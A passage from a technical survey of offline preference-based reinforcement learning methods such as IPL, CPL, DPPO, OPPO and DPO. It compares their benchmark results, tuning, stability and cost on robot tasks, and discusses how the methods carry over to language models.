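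APPO scored higher than the published IPL results on six of the eight tasks, and sometimes higher than IQL with true rewards. On sweeping, it scored only 26.8 percent, against 87.0 for the two-stage baseline. Both used the same reward model, so the gap must come from APPO's second stage. The baseline's score on lever pulling rose from 50.5 to 79.3 between the two papers, so differences of this size are hard to interpret when the scores come from different groups.

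### O-MAPL: several robots with one score

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), IPL's closest successor, extends it to teams of cooperating agents that each see only part of the situation. People compare recordings of the whole team, so the labels don't show which agent deserves the credit. O-MAPL gives each agent its own Q-function and adds these up with learned weights to get the team's Q-function. The implicit reward from the team's Q-function goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. Each agent's policy is then trained to imitate that agent's recorded actions, weighted by the team's advantage.

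Bui and colleagues prove that combining the agents' Q-values with a weighted sum keeps the preference objective concave in those values, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local solution, whereas combining them with a two-layer network loses this property. The proof treats the Q-values as free variables and does not extend to the weights of the neural networks that produce them.

Their penalty has the form −x²/2 + x, which is highest at x = 1, so it pulls implicit rewards towards 1, while IPL's pulls them towards 0. The preference labels don't justify either choice. In a task where the episode can end early, a bonus of 1 per step would favour continuing the episode.

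On 19 battles from the video game StarCraft II, O-MAPL won 35.1 percent on average when trained with rule-based labels, which marked the recording from the better dataset as preferred. Applying IPL to each agent separately gave 22.8 percent, less than the 25.8 percent from imitating the preferred recordings. Adding up the agents' values with equal weights gave 32.5 percent, so the learned weights contributed fairly little. A two-stage method reached 24.4 percent, but it used a different algorithm for its second stage. Labels from the language model GPT-4o led to more wins than the rule-based labels in most battles. Bui and colleagues had no human labels, and they acknowledge that O-MAPL needs many comparisons.

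### Other ways to fit values to preferences

*Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes the approach in general terms as Q-learning with the usual Bellman error replaced by the Q-function's error in predicting preferences. It relates this to ordinary Q-learning on binary rewards computed from the same comparisons, which would let people use existing algorithms unmodified.

Proxy Value Propagation (2023) learns from corrections by ranking a person's action above the one the robot had chosen whenever the person takes over the controls. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) argues that such pairs leave most of a continuous action space unconstrained, because many policies agree with the same ranking. IPL's labels have the same gap. The IQL version avoids the consequences by evaluating only recorded actions, but the small AWAC version estimates V from the action its own policy would take, and the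 comparisons may not have covered that action.

IPL also has the mismatch that PAWS removes. It fits sums over dozens of steps, but then weights the policy's imitation of each action by that action's own Q − V. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS, which uses segment-level advantages, consistently outperforms existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion.

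## Performance, stability and cost compared on control tasks

The four main direct methods differ in what they train and in their assumptions about what a preference means. The table compares them with the standard two-stage baseline, Preference Transformer (PT) followed by IQL.

| | DPPO | CPL | OPPO | IPL | PT + IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it trains | Preference predictor, policy | Policy | Encoder, policy, ideal point z* | Q-function, value function, policy | Reward model, Q-function, value function, policy |
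| People prefer the segment that | a good policy would follow more closely | has less regret | lies closer to an ideal trajectory | has the higher sum of rewards | has the higher weighted sum of history-dependent rewards |
| Dynamic programming | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlabelled recordings | Yes, the predictor labels them | Only with a predictor | Yes, for imitation | Optional, for the value function and the penalty | Yes, the reward model scores them |
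| Preference predictor | Yes | Only when labels are scarce | No | No | No |

CPL's entries are qualified because it was trained differently on the human-labelled datasets. In the MetaWorld experiments, it learned directly from at least 10,000 labels. The human-labelled datasets have only a few hundred comparisons each, so *Contrastive Preference Learning* uses DPPO's preference predictor to label more pairs, which adds a second training stage.

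### Four methods on the same human labels

All four methods were tested by their developers on the preference labels that Kim and colleagues made for the hopper and walker tasks. The table shows returns on the usual scale, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Method | Hopper medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker medium-replay | Walker medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
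| OPPO | 93.1 ± 1.3 | 107.8 ± 1.6 | 74.9 ± 0.7 | 106.4 ± 1.1 | 95.6 |
| DPPO | 73.2 ± 4.7 | 107.2 ± 5.2 | 50.9 ± 5.1 | 108.6 ± 0.1 | 85.0 |
| CPL | 72.4 ± 3.1 | 109.1 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 3.7 | 109.2 ± 0.2 | 84.8 |
| IPL | 73.6 ± 6.7 | 74.5 ± 10.1 | 59.9 ± 5.1 | 108.5 ± 0.6 | 79.1 |

All four methods score similarly on Walker medium-expert, between 106 and 110, and even plain imitation reached 99 in Yu and colleagues' runs. The differences between the methods' averages therefore come mostly from the other three datasets.

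DPPO and CPL score within three points of each other on every dataset. This is not very surprising, since their losses are similar on robot tasks and both used a predictor based on PT's architecture. But it suggests that CPL's regret-based theory made little practical difference here.

Both methods did badly on walker medium-replay. *Contrastive Preference Learning* suggests, based on discussions with Kim and colleagues, that the labels may not follow the regret model because a single person labelled this dataset using rules planned in advance. I doubt that this is the main reason, because DPPO does not assume regret and did just as badly. A shortage of labels is also an unlikely cause, since An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 labels for this dataset and still matched CPL.

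The labels contain enough information to do better, since PT reached 76.6 on walker medium-replay in the CPL experiments and a plain reward model reached 71.6. A Q-function could recombine the good and bad attempts in medium-replay recordings, but the lack of one does not seem to explain the low scores, because OPPO has no Q-function and scored 74.9, while IPL has one and scored 59.9. DPPO and CPL also share a predictor design, which could be the cause, but neither paper tests this.

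### How far to trust OPPO's lead

OPPO's lead of more than ten points is hard to reconcile with other results. On hopper medium-replay, OPPO scored 68.5 (standard deviation 22.8) with 500 scripted labels, while Kang and colleagues report 93.1 (standard deviation 1.3) with 500 human labels on the same recordings. Across the four datasets, a few hundred human labels gave a slightly higher average than 50,000 scripted ones (95.6 against 93.4).

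When Yu and colleagues ran OPPO's official code with scripted labels, it averaged 61.7 on these four datasets. They did not run it with the human labels, so the 95.6 could still be right, but someone else should reproduce it before anyone treats OPPO as the best of the four.

OPPO also uses a more powerful policy, a transformer that takes the last 20 steps as input, while the DPPO and IPL policies are two-layer networks that take only the current state. This may explain OPPO's results on the robot-arm datasets, which also have human labels from Kim and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent.

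| Dataset | OPPO | IPL | PT + IQL | IQL, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, one skilled operator | 94.7 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 98.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 75.3 | 74.8 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Can, mixed operators | 86.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| Average | 88.9 | 79.3 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

OPPO's entire lead over IPL comes from the recordings by operators of mixed ability. On the can task with those recordings, OPPO also beats IQL trained with true rewards by 30 points, so better modelling of human preferences is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A network that takes the last few movements as input may be able to identify which operator's style it is following and avoid blending a careful grasp with a clumsy one.

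Testing this would require training the same transformer on a learned reward. Kang and colleagues did so only for locomotion with scripted labels, and there OPPO had an advantage on the hopper alone.

### The baselines vary as much as the methods

The direct methods' averages run from 79.1 to 95.6, a range of about 16 points. The next table shows the scores different groups got with the same two-stage methods on the same four datasets. The plain reward model is an ordinary network that scores one state and action at a time. "Original" means the scores Kim and colleagues first published.

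| Method and source | Hopper medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker medium-replay | Walker medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT + IQL, DPPO experiments | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 109.8 ± 0.4 | 70.2 |
| PT + IQL, original | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 83.7 |
| PT + IQL, CPL experiments | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 88.1 |
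| Plain reward model + IQL, original | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 62.4 |
| Plain reward model + IQL, CPL experiments | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 80.1 |
| Plain reward model + IQL, IPL experiments | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 87.8 |
| IQL with true rewards, original | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 73.6 ± 41.5 | 73.1 ± 8.1 | 107.8 ± 2.2 | 84.4 |
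| IQL with true rewards, DPPO experiments | 100.5 ± 1.4 | 84.1 ± 24.1 | 74.8 ± 3.4 | 107.5 ± 4.4 | 91.7 |

PT's average ranges from 70.2 to 88.1 across papers, a wider range than that between the direct methods. Whether a direct method outperforms PT therefore depends mainly on which paper's PT scores are used. DPPO and CPL have nearly the same average, but DPPO scores 15 points above PT in its own paper, while CPL scores 3 points below PT in its own. DPPO would also have scored below PT if its paper had obtained the PT scores from the CPL experiments.

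Almost all of PT's deficit in the DPPO experiments comes from the two medium-replay datasets. Having fewer labels may have hurt PT on walker medium-replay, where An and colleagues used 100 instead of 500. They write that 100 labels are enough for reasonable performance, but PT scored 28 points less there than Kim and colleagues had reported. Fewer labels cannot explain the 25-point drop on hopper medium-replay, where PT had all 500. An and colleagues ran IQL with its default settings, which may not have suited PT's rewards.

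The choice of offline algorithm also affects scores. When An and colleagues replaced IQL with CQL, PT's score rose from 67.8 to 89.2 on hopper medium-expert but fell from 109.8 to 77.7 on walker medium-expert. Across the four datasets, CQL averaged 94.1 with true rewards and 67.2 with PT's rewards. This gap is good evidence that PT's rewards were poor in these runs, but much weaker evidence that learned rewards must be poor.

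The plain reward model averaged 62.4 in the original experiments. Hejna and Sadigh kept IQL and the same labels but tuned the reward model carefully and trained it on random shorter stretches of each segment, which raised the average to 87.8. This 25-point gain came from improving the reward model, which the direct methods remove, and it is larger than the gap between the best and worst direct methods.

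It also weakens the original case for PT. Kim and colleagues' results suggested that a reward model needed a transformer to do well on these labels, but the tuned plain model scored higher than PT in two of their three comparisons.

Across all eight human-labelled datasets, including the robot arm, the tuned plain reward model averaged 83.7, compared with 79.2 for both IPL and the original PT. Hejna and Sadigh write that IPL matches or beats the reward model on six of the eight. This is true if scores within 5 percent of the best count as equal, as they do in their tables, but the reward model's actual score was higher on six of the eight.

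The average for IQL with true rewards differs by 7 points between two papers, even though it uses no preferences or reward model. That gap is a rough guide to how large a difference between papers must be to be meaningful, and DPPO's 6-point lead over IPL is smaller.

Some of the datasets are also poor tests of whether a method has learned what people want. Hejna and Sadigh included B-REX, which fits a linear reward function to random combinations of the state and action values. This crude reward scored 85.1 on hopper medium-expert, more than IPL (74.5) or the original PT (69.0). It scored only 10.3 on walker medium-replay, which is therefore a more demanding test and is the dataset where DPPO and CPL did worst.

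### Runs, checkpoints and tuning

The groups also measured scores differently. Kang and colleagues averaged three training runs, while An and colleagues averaged five, as did Hejna and Sadigh. In the DPPO and IPL locomotion experiments, each policy evaluation covers only ten episodes, which adds some noise.

The choice of checkpoint can matter more. Suppose two training runs each save three policies. The first run's policies score 80, 70 and 50, and the second run's score 40, 70 and 60. There are at least three ways to summarise them:

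- The average of the final policies is 55.
- The highest point of the averaged curve is 70.
- The average of each run's own best policy is 75.

Hejna and Sadigh used the final policy for the human-labelled datasets and the highest point of the averaged curve for MetaWorld. They note that the third option, used in the paper that introduced the Robomimic benchmark, is even more optimistic. Kang and colleagues do not state their rule.

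The strict rule lowers IPL's results because IPL's scores often peak early. Stopping at the peak on hopper medium-replay alone would have raised its four-dataset average from 79.1 to about 82.

The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Hejna and Sadigh show that training a reward model for too few or too many steps hurts the policy. IPL has no reward model to tune and adds only one setting, the strength of its penalty.

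The other direct methods do less well by this standard, so dropping the reward model does not by itself make a method easy to tune. DPPO needs values for the weight λ, the smoothness penalty, the typical shift between overlapping clips and all the settings of its predictor. OPPO needs a summary length, a margin, two loss weights and a separate learning rate for z*. The best values for several of these settings differed between datasets. On half-cheetah medium-expert, for example, OPPO used different loss weights and a tenfold higher learning rate for z*.

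### Does removing the reward model make training more stable?

Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL's results varied less between runs than those of any other method they compared. Its standard deviation averaged 4.8 points over the eight human-labelled datasets, compared with 8.2 for the tuned plain reward model and 9.1 for PT. They attribute this to the absence of reward-model errors.

The same table has evidence against this explanation, because IQL with *true* rewards has an average standard deviation of 11.0, higher than with either learned reward. True rewards have no errors to pass on, so much of the variation must come from elsewhere, such as the offline algorithm or the few episodes used to test each policy.

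IPL's advantage over the tuned reward model also comes from a single dataset. On hopper medium-replay, the reward model scored 70.2 with a standard deviation of 35.0. Four runs at 86 and one at 8 would give almost exactly these numbers, so one failed run may explain the whole advantage. Without this dataset, the average standard deviations are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the reward model.

A failed run is still serious for someone who trains one policy and puts it on a robot, but a low spread is only useful if the typical score is good. CPL's scores on walker medium-replay, for example, varied little but were poor (48.3 ± 3.7). On hopper medium-expert, the reward model had both a higher score and a lower spread than IPL (103.0 ± 5.6 against 74.5 ± 10.1).

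Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives a crude estimate of the score in an unlucky run. Over the eight datasets, this estimate is 75.5 for the reward model and 74.4 for IPL. By this measure, IPL's lower spread almost makes up for its lower average, but not enough to give a reason to prefer IPL.

The evidence for DPPO's stability is stronger in its own paper, where its standard deviation averages 3.8 on the four shared datasets, against 24.6 for PT. However, PT's figure is 12.1 in the original experiments and 5.3 in the CPL experiments, so PT is not always as unstable as An and colleagues found.

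The large spread also means that some of PT's runs went well. On walker medium-replay, five PT runs averaged 43.3 with a standard deviation of 39.8, so at least one must have scored above 60, about ten points more than DPPO's average. Someone with a simulator could train five policies with PT and keep the best, but DPPO would be better for anyone who cannot test policies before using them.

The MetaWorld results are mixed. IPL had a lower average spread than the baseline at three of the four label counts, but the largest difference (4.0 against 13.1, with 2,000 labels) reflects the baseline's erratic runs on two or three tasks. CPL and P-IQL had the same average standard deviation, 3.6, across the 24 combinations of task and dataset in the first version of the CPL paper.

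All these comparisons use only three to five runs, which is too few to measure the spread of scores well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one with five runs, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. OPPO's tiny spreads on the human labels are therefore much less informative than they look.

### Parameters, hours and labels

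The clearest measurement of computing cost comes from CPL's experiments with images. For 200,000 training steps on one graphics card, *Contrastive Preference Learning* reports:

| | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Training time | 16.5 hours | 10.2 hours |

CPL has less than a quarter of the parameters but still takes more than 60 percent of the time, probably partly because it processes long segments.

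These figures also leave out the predictor that CPL needs when labels are scarce. The predictor uses PT's architecture, and a transformer of PT's size would be far larger than the small reward network in a plain two-stage method. CPL may therefore have more parameters to train than that method when learning from human labels.

Hejna and Sadigh give parameter counts for the methods in their comparison:

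| Method | Parameters |
|---|---|
| PT + IQL | 2,942,218 |
| LSTM reward model + IQL | 508,746 |
| Plain reward model + IQL | 348,426 |
| IPL | 278,537 |

IPL has less than a tenth of PT's parameters, but most of that reduction comes from not using a transformer. The plain reward model, which scored higher than IPL on average, does not use one either. IPL has 69,889 (20 percent) fewer parameters than that model, which is exactly the size of one two-layer reward network for the hopper.

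The savings from leaving out a reward model hardly matter for robots of this kind. Hejna and Sadigh ran every experiment on ordinary processors, with one core and 8 gigabytes of memory per run. A reward model also adds no computation after training, because only the policy runs on the robot. OPPO needs the most computation of the four at that stage, because its policy is a transformer that processes 20 steps of history for every action. The savings would matter more for very large networks, where a reward model can be as big as the policy.

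Reducing the number of labels a method needs would save far more time than reducing its number of parameters. Watching 500 pairs of three-second clips one after the other takes at least 50 minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 comparisons in CPL's sparse MetaWorld datasets would take about 17 hours, longer than the training itself, and OPPO's 50,000 scripted comparisons would take more than 80 hours.

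Here DPPO has the best evidence among the direct methods, because it beat PT at every number of human labels An and colleagues tried. But their PT was the weakest of the three versions, so it is unclear whether DPPO would also beat a better-tuned one.

### Tests by other groups

Direct methods usually match or beat the two-stage baseline in the papers that introduced them, but they do worse when other people test them. The table lists average scores from tests described in earlier sections, all of which used scripted or rule-based labels. The scores are success or win rates in percent, except in the locomotion row, which gives returns.

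| Tested by | Tasks | Direct method | Two-stage baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Listwise Reward Estimation* (2024) | Eight MetaWorld tasks, 500 labels | IPL: 23.8 | 40.4 |
| *Listwise Reward Estimation* (2024) | Same tasks, 1,000 labels | IPL: 29.9 | 43.8 |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | Nine locomotion datasets | OPPO: 59.2 | 65.7 |
| *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) | Six MetaWorld tasks, four datasets | CPL: 44.1 | 60.4 |
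| Bui and colleagues (2025) | 19 StarCraft II battles | IPL for each agent: 22.8 | 24.4 |

The two-stage baseline is ahead in every row. DPPO is missing because its results in *Listwise Reward Estimation* were too uneven for an average to mean much.

These tests are also biased toward the new methods, because each group was introducing its own and had little reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's. Less tuning could hurt a direct method more than IQL with a reward model, whose settings many people have already worked out. The CPL row probably exaggerates the gap, since CPL did much better when the same group ran it on the original recordings. The StarCraft difference is small, and IPL was not designed for teams.

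Even so, bad luck with settings is unlikely to have affected three different direct methods in four separate papers. More likely, developers tune their own method most carefully, whether or not it uses a reward model. The IPL experiments support this explanation, because the developers of a direct method put real effort into tuning the reward-model baseline there, and the baseline performed better.

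Kang and Oh's APPO, a newer method that keeps a reward model, scored more than twice as high as IPL on the eight MetaWorld tasks. Most of that advantage is not specific to APPO, because in their re-run the plain two-stage baseline came within five points of APPO's score. But PPL, the direct method that extends CPL, beat P-IQL by about five points on average in its developers' tests.

None of these independent tests used human labels, and none included all four direct methods. A fair comparison would give every method the same recordings, labels, policy network and tuning budget, and would set the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance. It would also need more than five runs per method. This would take little compute for the hopper and the walker, because a run of IPL or the plain reward model needs only one processor core.

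## How the three approaches carry over to language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it assigns each token a probability of coming next. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so an answer takes the place of a segment.

Learning from preferences avoids several difficulties when it is applied to text instead of robots. The next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so transitions are not random. The vocabulary is finite, so a computer can sum over every possible action, which it cannot do for continuous motor commands. The two answers being compared also start from the same prompt and run to their end, while two robot segments usually start in different states and stop partway through a task.

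The predicted preference between two complete answers to the same prompt is the same whether people judge by reward or by regret. An answer's regret is the value of the prompt under the best policy minus the answer's total reward. Both answers share the prompt, so its value cancels when their regrets are compared.

### DPO and its links to CPL and IPL

Two-stage training for language models first fits a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. It then looks for the policy that maximises

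$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where the reference policy π_ref is usually the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. PPO is the usual algorithm for the search. But the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it sums over every possible answer.

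Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others published in 2023, avoids Z by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* gives the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big).$$

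Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives them 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios, log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, differ by 1, just as the rewards do.

CPL leads to DPO's loss when a segment consists of one action, the complete answer. CPL replaces the optimal advantage with α log π*. If the training objective penalises distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding unpredictability, the same derivation gives β log(π*/π_ref). The difference between this term for the preferred answer and for the rejected one is the expression inside DPO's loss. Plain CPL corresponds to DPO with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability.

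A complete answer has no next state, so IPL's implicit reward is Q, and fitting Q to the labels is the same as training a reward model. IPL differs in how it then gets a policy, which it does by imitating recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with Q. The exact solution of that step is the behaviour policy multiplied by those weights, which is the equation for π* above with the behaviour policy as the reference. IPL keeps Q and the policy in separate networks, whereas DPO solves the equation for Q and trains only the policy.

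### Logits as a Q-function

Treating an answer as one action ignores that the model writes it token by token. Standard two-stage training is inconsistent because its reward model scores the whole answer, but PPO learns a value for every token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO with each token as an action.

A language model outputs a number called a *logit* for every token and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the best policy's probabilities come from its Q-values in the same way. So we can read the logits as Q-values and compute the value of a state from them with the formula in CPL's derivation, using β in place of α.

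With the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the Bellman equation is

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Solving it for the reward, as IPL does, and substituting β log π* for Q* − V* gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Suppose a two-token answer has a reward of 0 for its first token and 2 for its second. The prompt has a value of 1, the text after the first token has a value of 1.5, and the finished answer has a value of 0. The first token's log-ratio is then 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the second's is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The first token gets credit for raising the value, even though its reward is 0. When the log-ratios are summed over the answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the prompt's value. The prompt's value also cancels when two answers to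 the same prompt are compared, which gives DPO's loss again.

In a language model, V comes from the same logits that supply Q, and it cancels out, so it does not appear in the loss. This removes IPL's main weakness, a reward that changes during training. The method of Rafailov and colleagues also does not need a discount factor below 1, whereas IPL's inversion does.

DPO can provably represent any per-token reward function, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. But training on labels for whole answers may still divide the credit wrongly among the tokens. Every language model is also the optimal Q-function for some reward, but this means little because it is equally true of a network with random weights. CPL's consistency result has the same limitation. Nor can a single logit be read as a definite Q-value, because adding 10 to all the logits in a state changes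 the supposed Q-values but leaves the policy unchanged.

The evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly comes from a few worked examples. In one, a Reddit user had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed at both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues call this an encouraging early sign that needs a larger study.

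They also tested whether searching for more probable answers produces better ones, as it should if the log-ratios measure reward. They used beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial answers raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Optimising a policy too hard against a separate reward model can cause the same kind of failure, so doing without a reward model does not prevent it.

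### A regret-based loss for text

In robotics, PPL extended CPL by taking into account which policy made each recording. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt it to text. (The first author is Suhwan Kim, who did not work on Preference Transformer.) Their method, RePO, scores an answer of T tokens by

$$S(y)=\alpha\sum_t\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{k>t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}\Big],$$

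where μ is the model that wrote the answer. The loss is −log logistic(S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)). The first term is DPO's score. The second is PPL's penalty for how the writer continues. A version called RePO_det leaves out μ when it is unknown, as PPL does.

The original argument for PPL is that a learner may attribute the results of a poor policy to chance. This does not apply to text, where chance plays no part. Suhwan Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue instead that someone judging an unfinished piece of reasoning imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done differently. This psychological argument is plausible, but their main experiments compare finished answers, which have no continuation to imagine.

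The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for RePO's results, which is that the loss gives later tokens more weight. Each token's log-probability appears once in the first term and again in the averages for all the tokens before it. In a four-token answer, the four log-probabilities have total weights of 1, 1.33, 1.83 and 2.83. In a 100-token answer, the last token counts about six times as much as the first. The probabilities under μ and π_ref are constants during training, so they affect only how strongly each pair influences the policy. RePO is therefore close to a DPO loss that emphasises the end of an answer, where a mathematical solution states its result. Running DPO with the same token weights would show how much of RePO's gain comes from the weighting.

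For general conversation, Suhwan Kim and colleagues collected answers from four Qwen models to 16,000 prompts. GPT-5-mini scored the answers, and each training pair consists of the best answer and a random other one. For mathematics, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions per problem, and each pair consists of a correct solution and an incorrect one. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of conversation prompts for which GPT-4.1 judges the answers, and the percentage of problems solved on MATH. RPO is DPO with an added imitation term. KTO uses answers individually labelled as good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

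| Method | Arena-Hard, Qwen3 1.7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3 4B | MATH, Qwen3 1.7B | MATH, Qwen3 4B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4 | 25.4 | 48.5 | 61.2 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 23.4 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 34.6 |
| RPO | 17.7 | 41.9 | 50.3 | 63.4 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 30.4 | 63.9 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 42.8 |
| RePO | 27.1 | 60.1 | 54.5 | 65.5 | – |
| RePO_det | 26.6 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 65.7 | 46.5 |

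RePO beats DPO in every column where both have a score, but the paper's claim that RePO consistently outperforms existing methods is too strong. KTO beats RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and on MATH with the 4B model. On AlpacaEval 2, another conversation benchmark, RePO beat KTO with the smaller model by 36.6 to 34.7 after a correction for answer length.

The mathematics comparison also favours RePO, because Suhwan Kim and colleagues searched for good settings only for their own two methods. They trained RePO with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. They repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, which varied how the trained models sampled their answers but not the training. In that evaluation, KTO scored higher than RePO on MATH at both model sizes.

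DPO's MATH score with the 4B model differs between two parts of the paper. It is 56.7 in the main results but 63.7, without extra data, in a later ablation. RePO scores 65.5 in both, so its lead is either 8.8 or 1.8 points.

The same discrepancy weakens an experiment on unfinished answers. Suhwan Kim and colleagues cut 16 to 80 tokens off the end of correct solutions, labelled the cut versions as worse, and added about 30,000 such pairs to the training data. With the 1.7B model, DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's stayed at about 80. They conclude that RePO already has a preference for finished answers that DPO must learn from data. But DPO scores 77.3 in the main results without the extra pairs, so the gain may just be the difference between two DPO runs.

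Nothing in these experiments tests whether people judge text by regret, since a language model or an answer checker supplied all the labels.

### DPPO's language test

An and colleagues, who developed DPPO, also tried it on a language model in a small experiment that they call preliminary. They trained a preference predictor on human comparisons and fine-tuned the model with either DPPO or PPO.

| Method | Average reward | Gain over the original model | KL divergence | Human win rate |
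|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.335 | 1.192 | 0.0091 | 0.667 |
| DPPO | 4.515 | 1.372 | 0.0083 | 0.697 |

The human win rates differ by three percentage points. Distinguishing such a gap from chance with the usual 95 percent confidence would take nearly 2,000 independent judgements per method. An and colleagues reasonably describe the two methods as comparable.

The average reward is more puzzling, because PPO maximises it directly and still scored lower than DPPO. This suggests that more tuning or longer training could have improved PPO. An and colleagues see a different advantage in DPPO, which is that it does not have to assume, as PPO usually does with language models, that the whole reward arrives with the last token.

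### Q-learning and written feedback

For text, the closest counterpart of IPL is DPO, since DPO fits the Q-function that the logits define. Other methods that train a language model as a Q-function start from rewards, so they could not replace IPL without a source of rewards. *Q-SFT* (2024) uses supervised fine-tuning to train the Q-function for tasks with several turns, such as dialogue. It was a response to the fact that ordinary value learning differs so much from predicting the next token that researchers often add new output layers with untrained weights. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trains the logits directly as Q-values on a path-finding task, where the model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for stepping between points that are not connected.

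Q-functions could become more useful when a model talks to someone or uses a tool. Suppose an assistant searches sensibly for a flight, but the last seat sells out a second before it can book. A person who judges by the outcome rejects the recording, and DPO makes the sensible search less likely. DPO's derivation assumes that the next state is known exactly, but here it depends on other customers. The values of the intermediate states therefore no longer cancel, which leaves a term that depends on luck. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training DPO on complete recordings of such agents, but their proof does not cover unpredictable next states. CPL could handle them if people judged the assistant's decisions and ignored its bad luck. In 2023, *Contrastive Preference Learning* named dialogue over several turns as a promising use, but noted the lack of a known dataset with preferences over multiple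 steps.

Information matching adapts naturally to text because words can replace OPPO's context vector. Chain of Hindsight (2023) trains a model on answers paired with written feedback, then prompts it for an answer that would receive good feedback. The prompt replaces the ideal point z*, so there is no need to search for a vector that might drift away from the data.

Such a model learns by imitation, so it never has to push an answer's probability down. But it uses part of its capacity to learn to write bad answers, and it may ignore the feedback in the prompt, much as CAMP's developers found that a diffusion model can ignore its target. Suhwan Kim and colleagues chose five existing methods as baselines in 2026, and none of them works this way. That is only one group's choice, but it is consistent with the wider field, where losses on pairs and on good-or-bad labels have become the standard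 comparison.

### How a preferred answer can lose probability

DPO's loss, like CPL's, depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of 0.10 each, and β = 1. The loss starts at 0.693. After some training, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.08 and the rejected one 0.01. Their ratios to the reference are 0.8 and 0.1, the predicted preference is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, and the loss has dropped to 0.118. The total probability of all other answers, which nobody has compared, has risen from 0.80 to 0.91.

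Rafailov and colleagues observed this when they trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it by imitation and then applied DPO. The log-ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell below zero, while the gap between them grew. Without the imitation stage, the log-ratios of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. CPL behaved similarly on the bin-picking task, where the log-ratios increased when training skipped imitation.

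They explain the fall with an identity:

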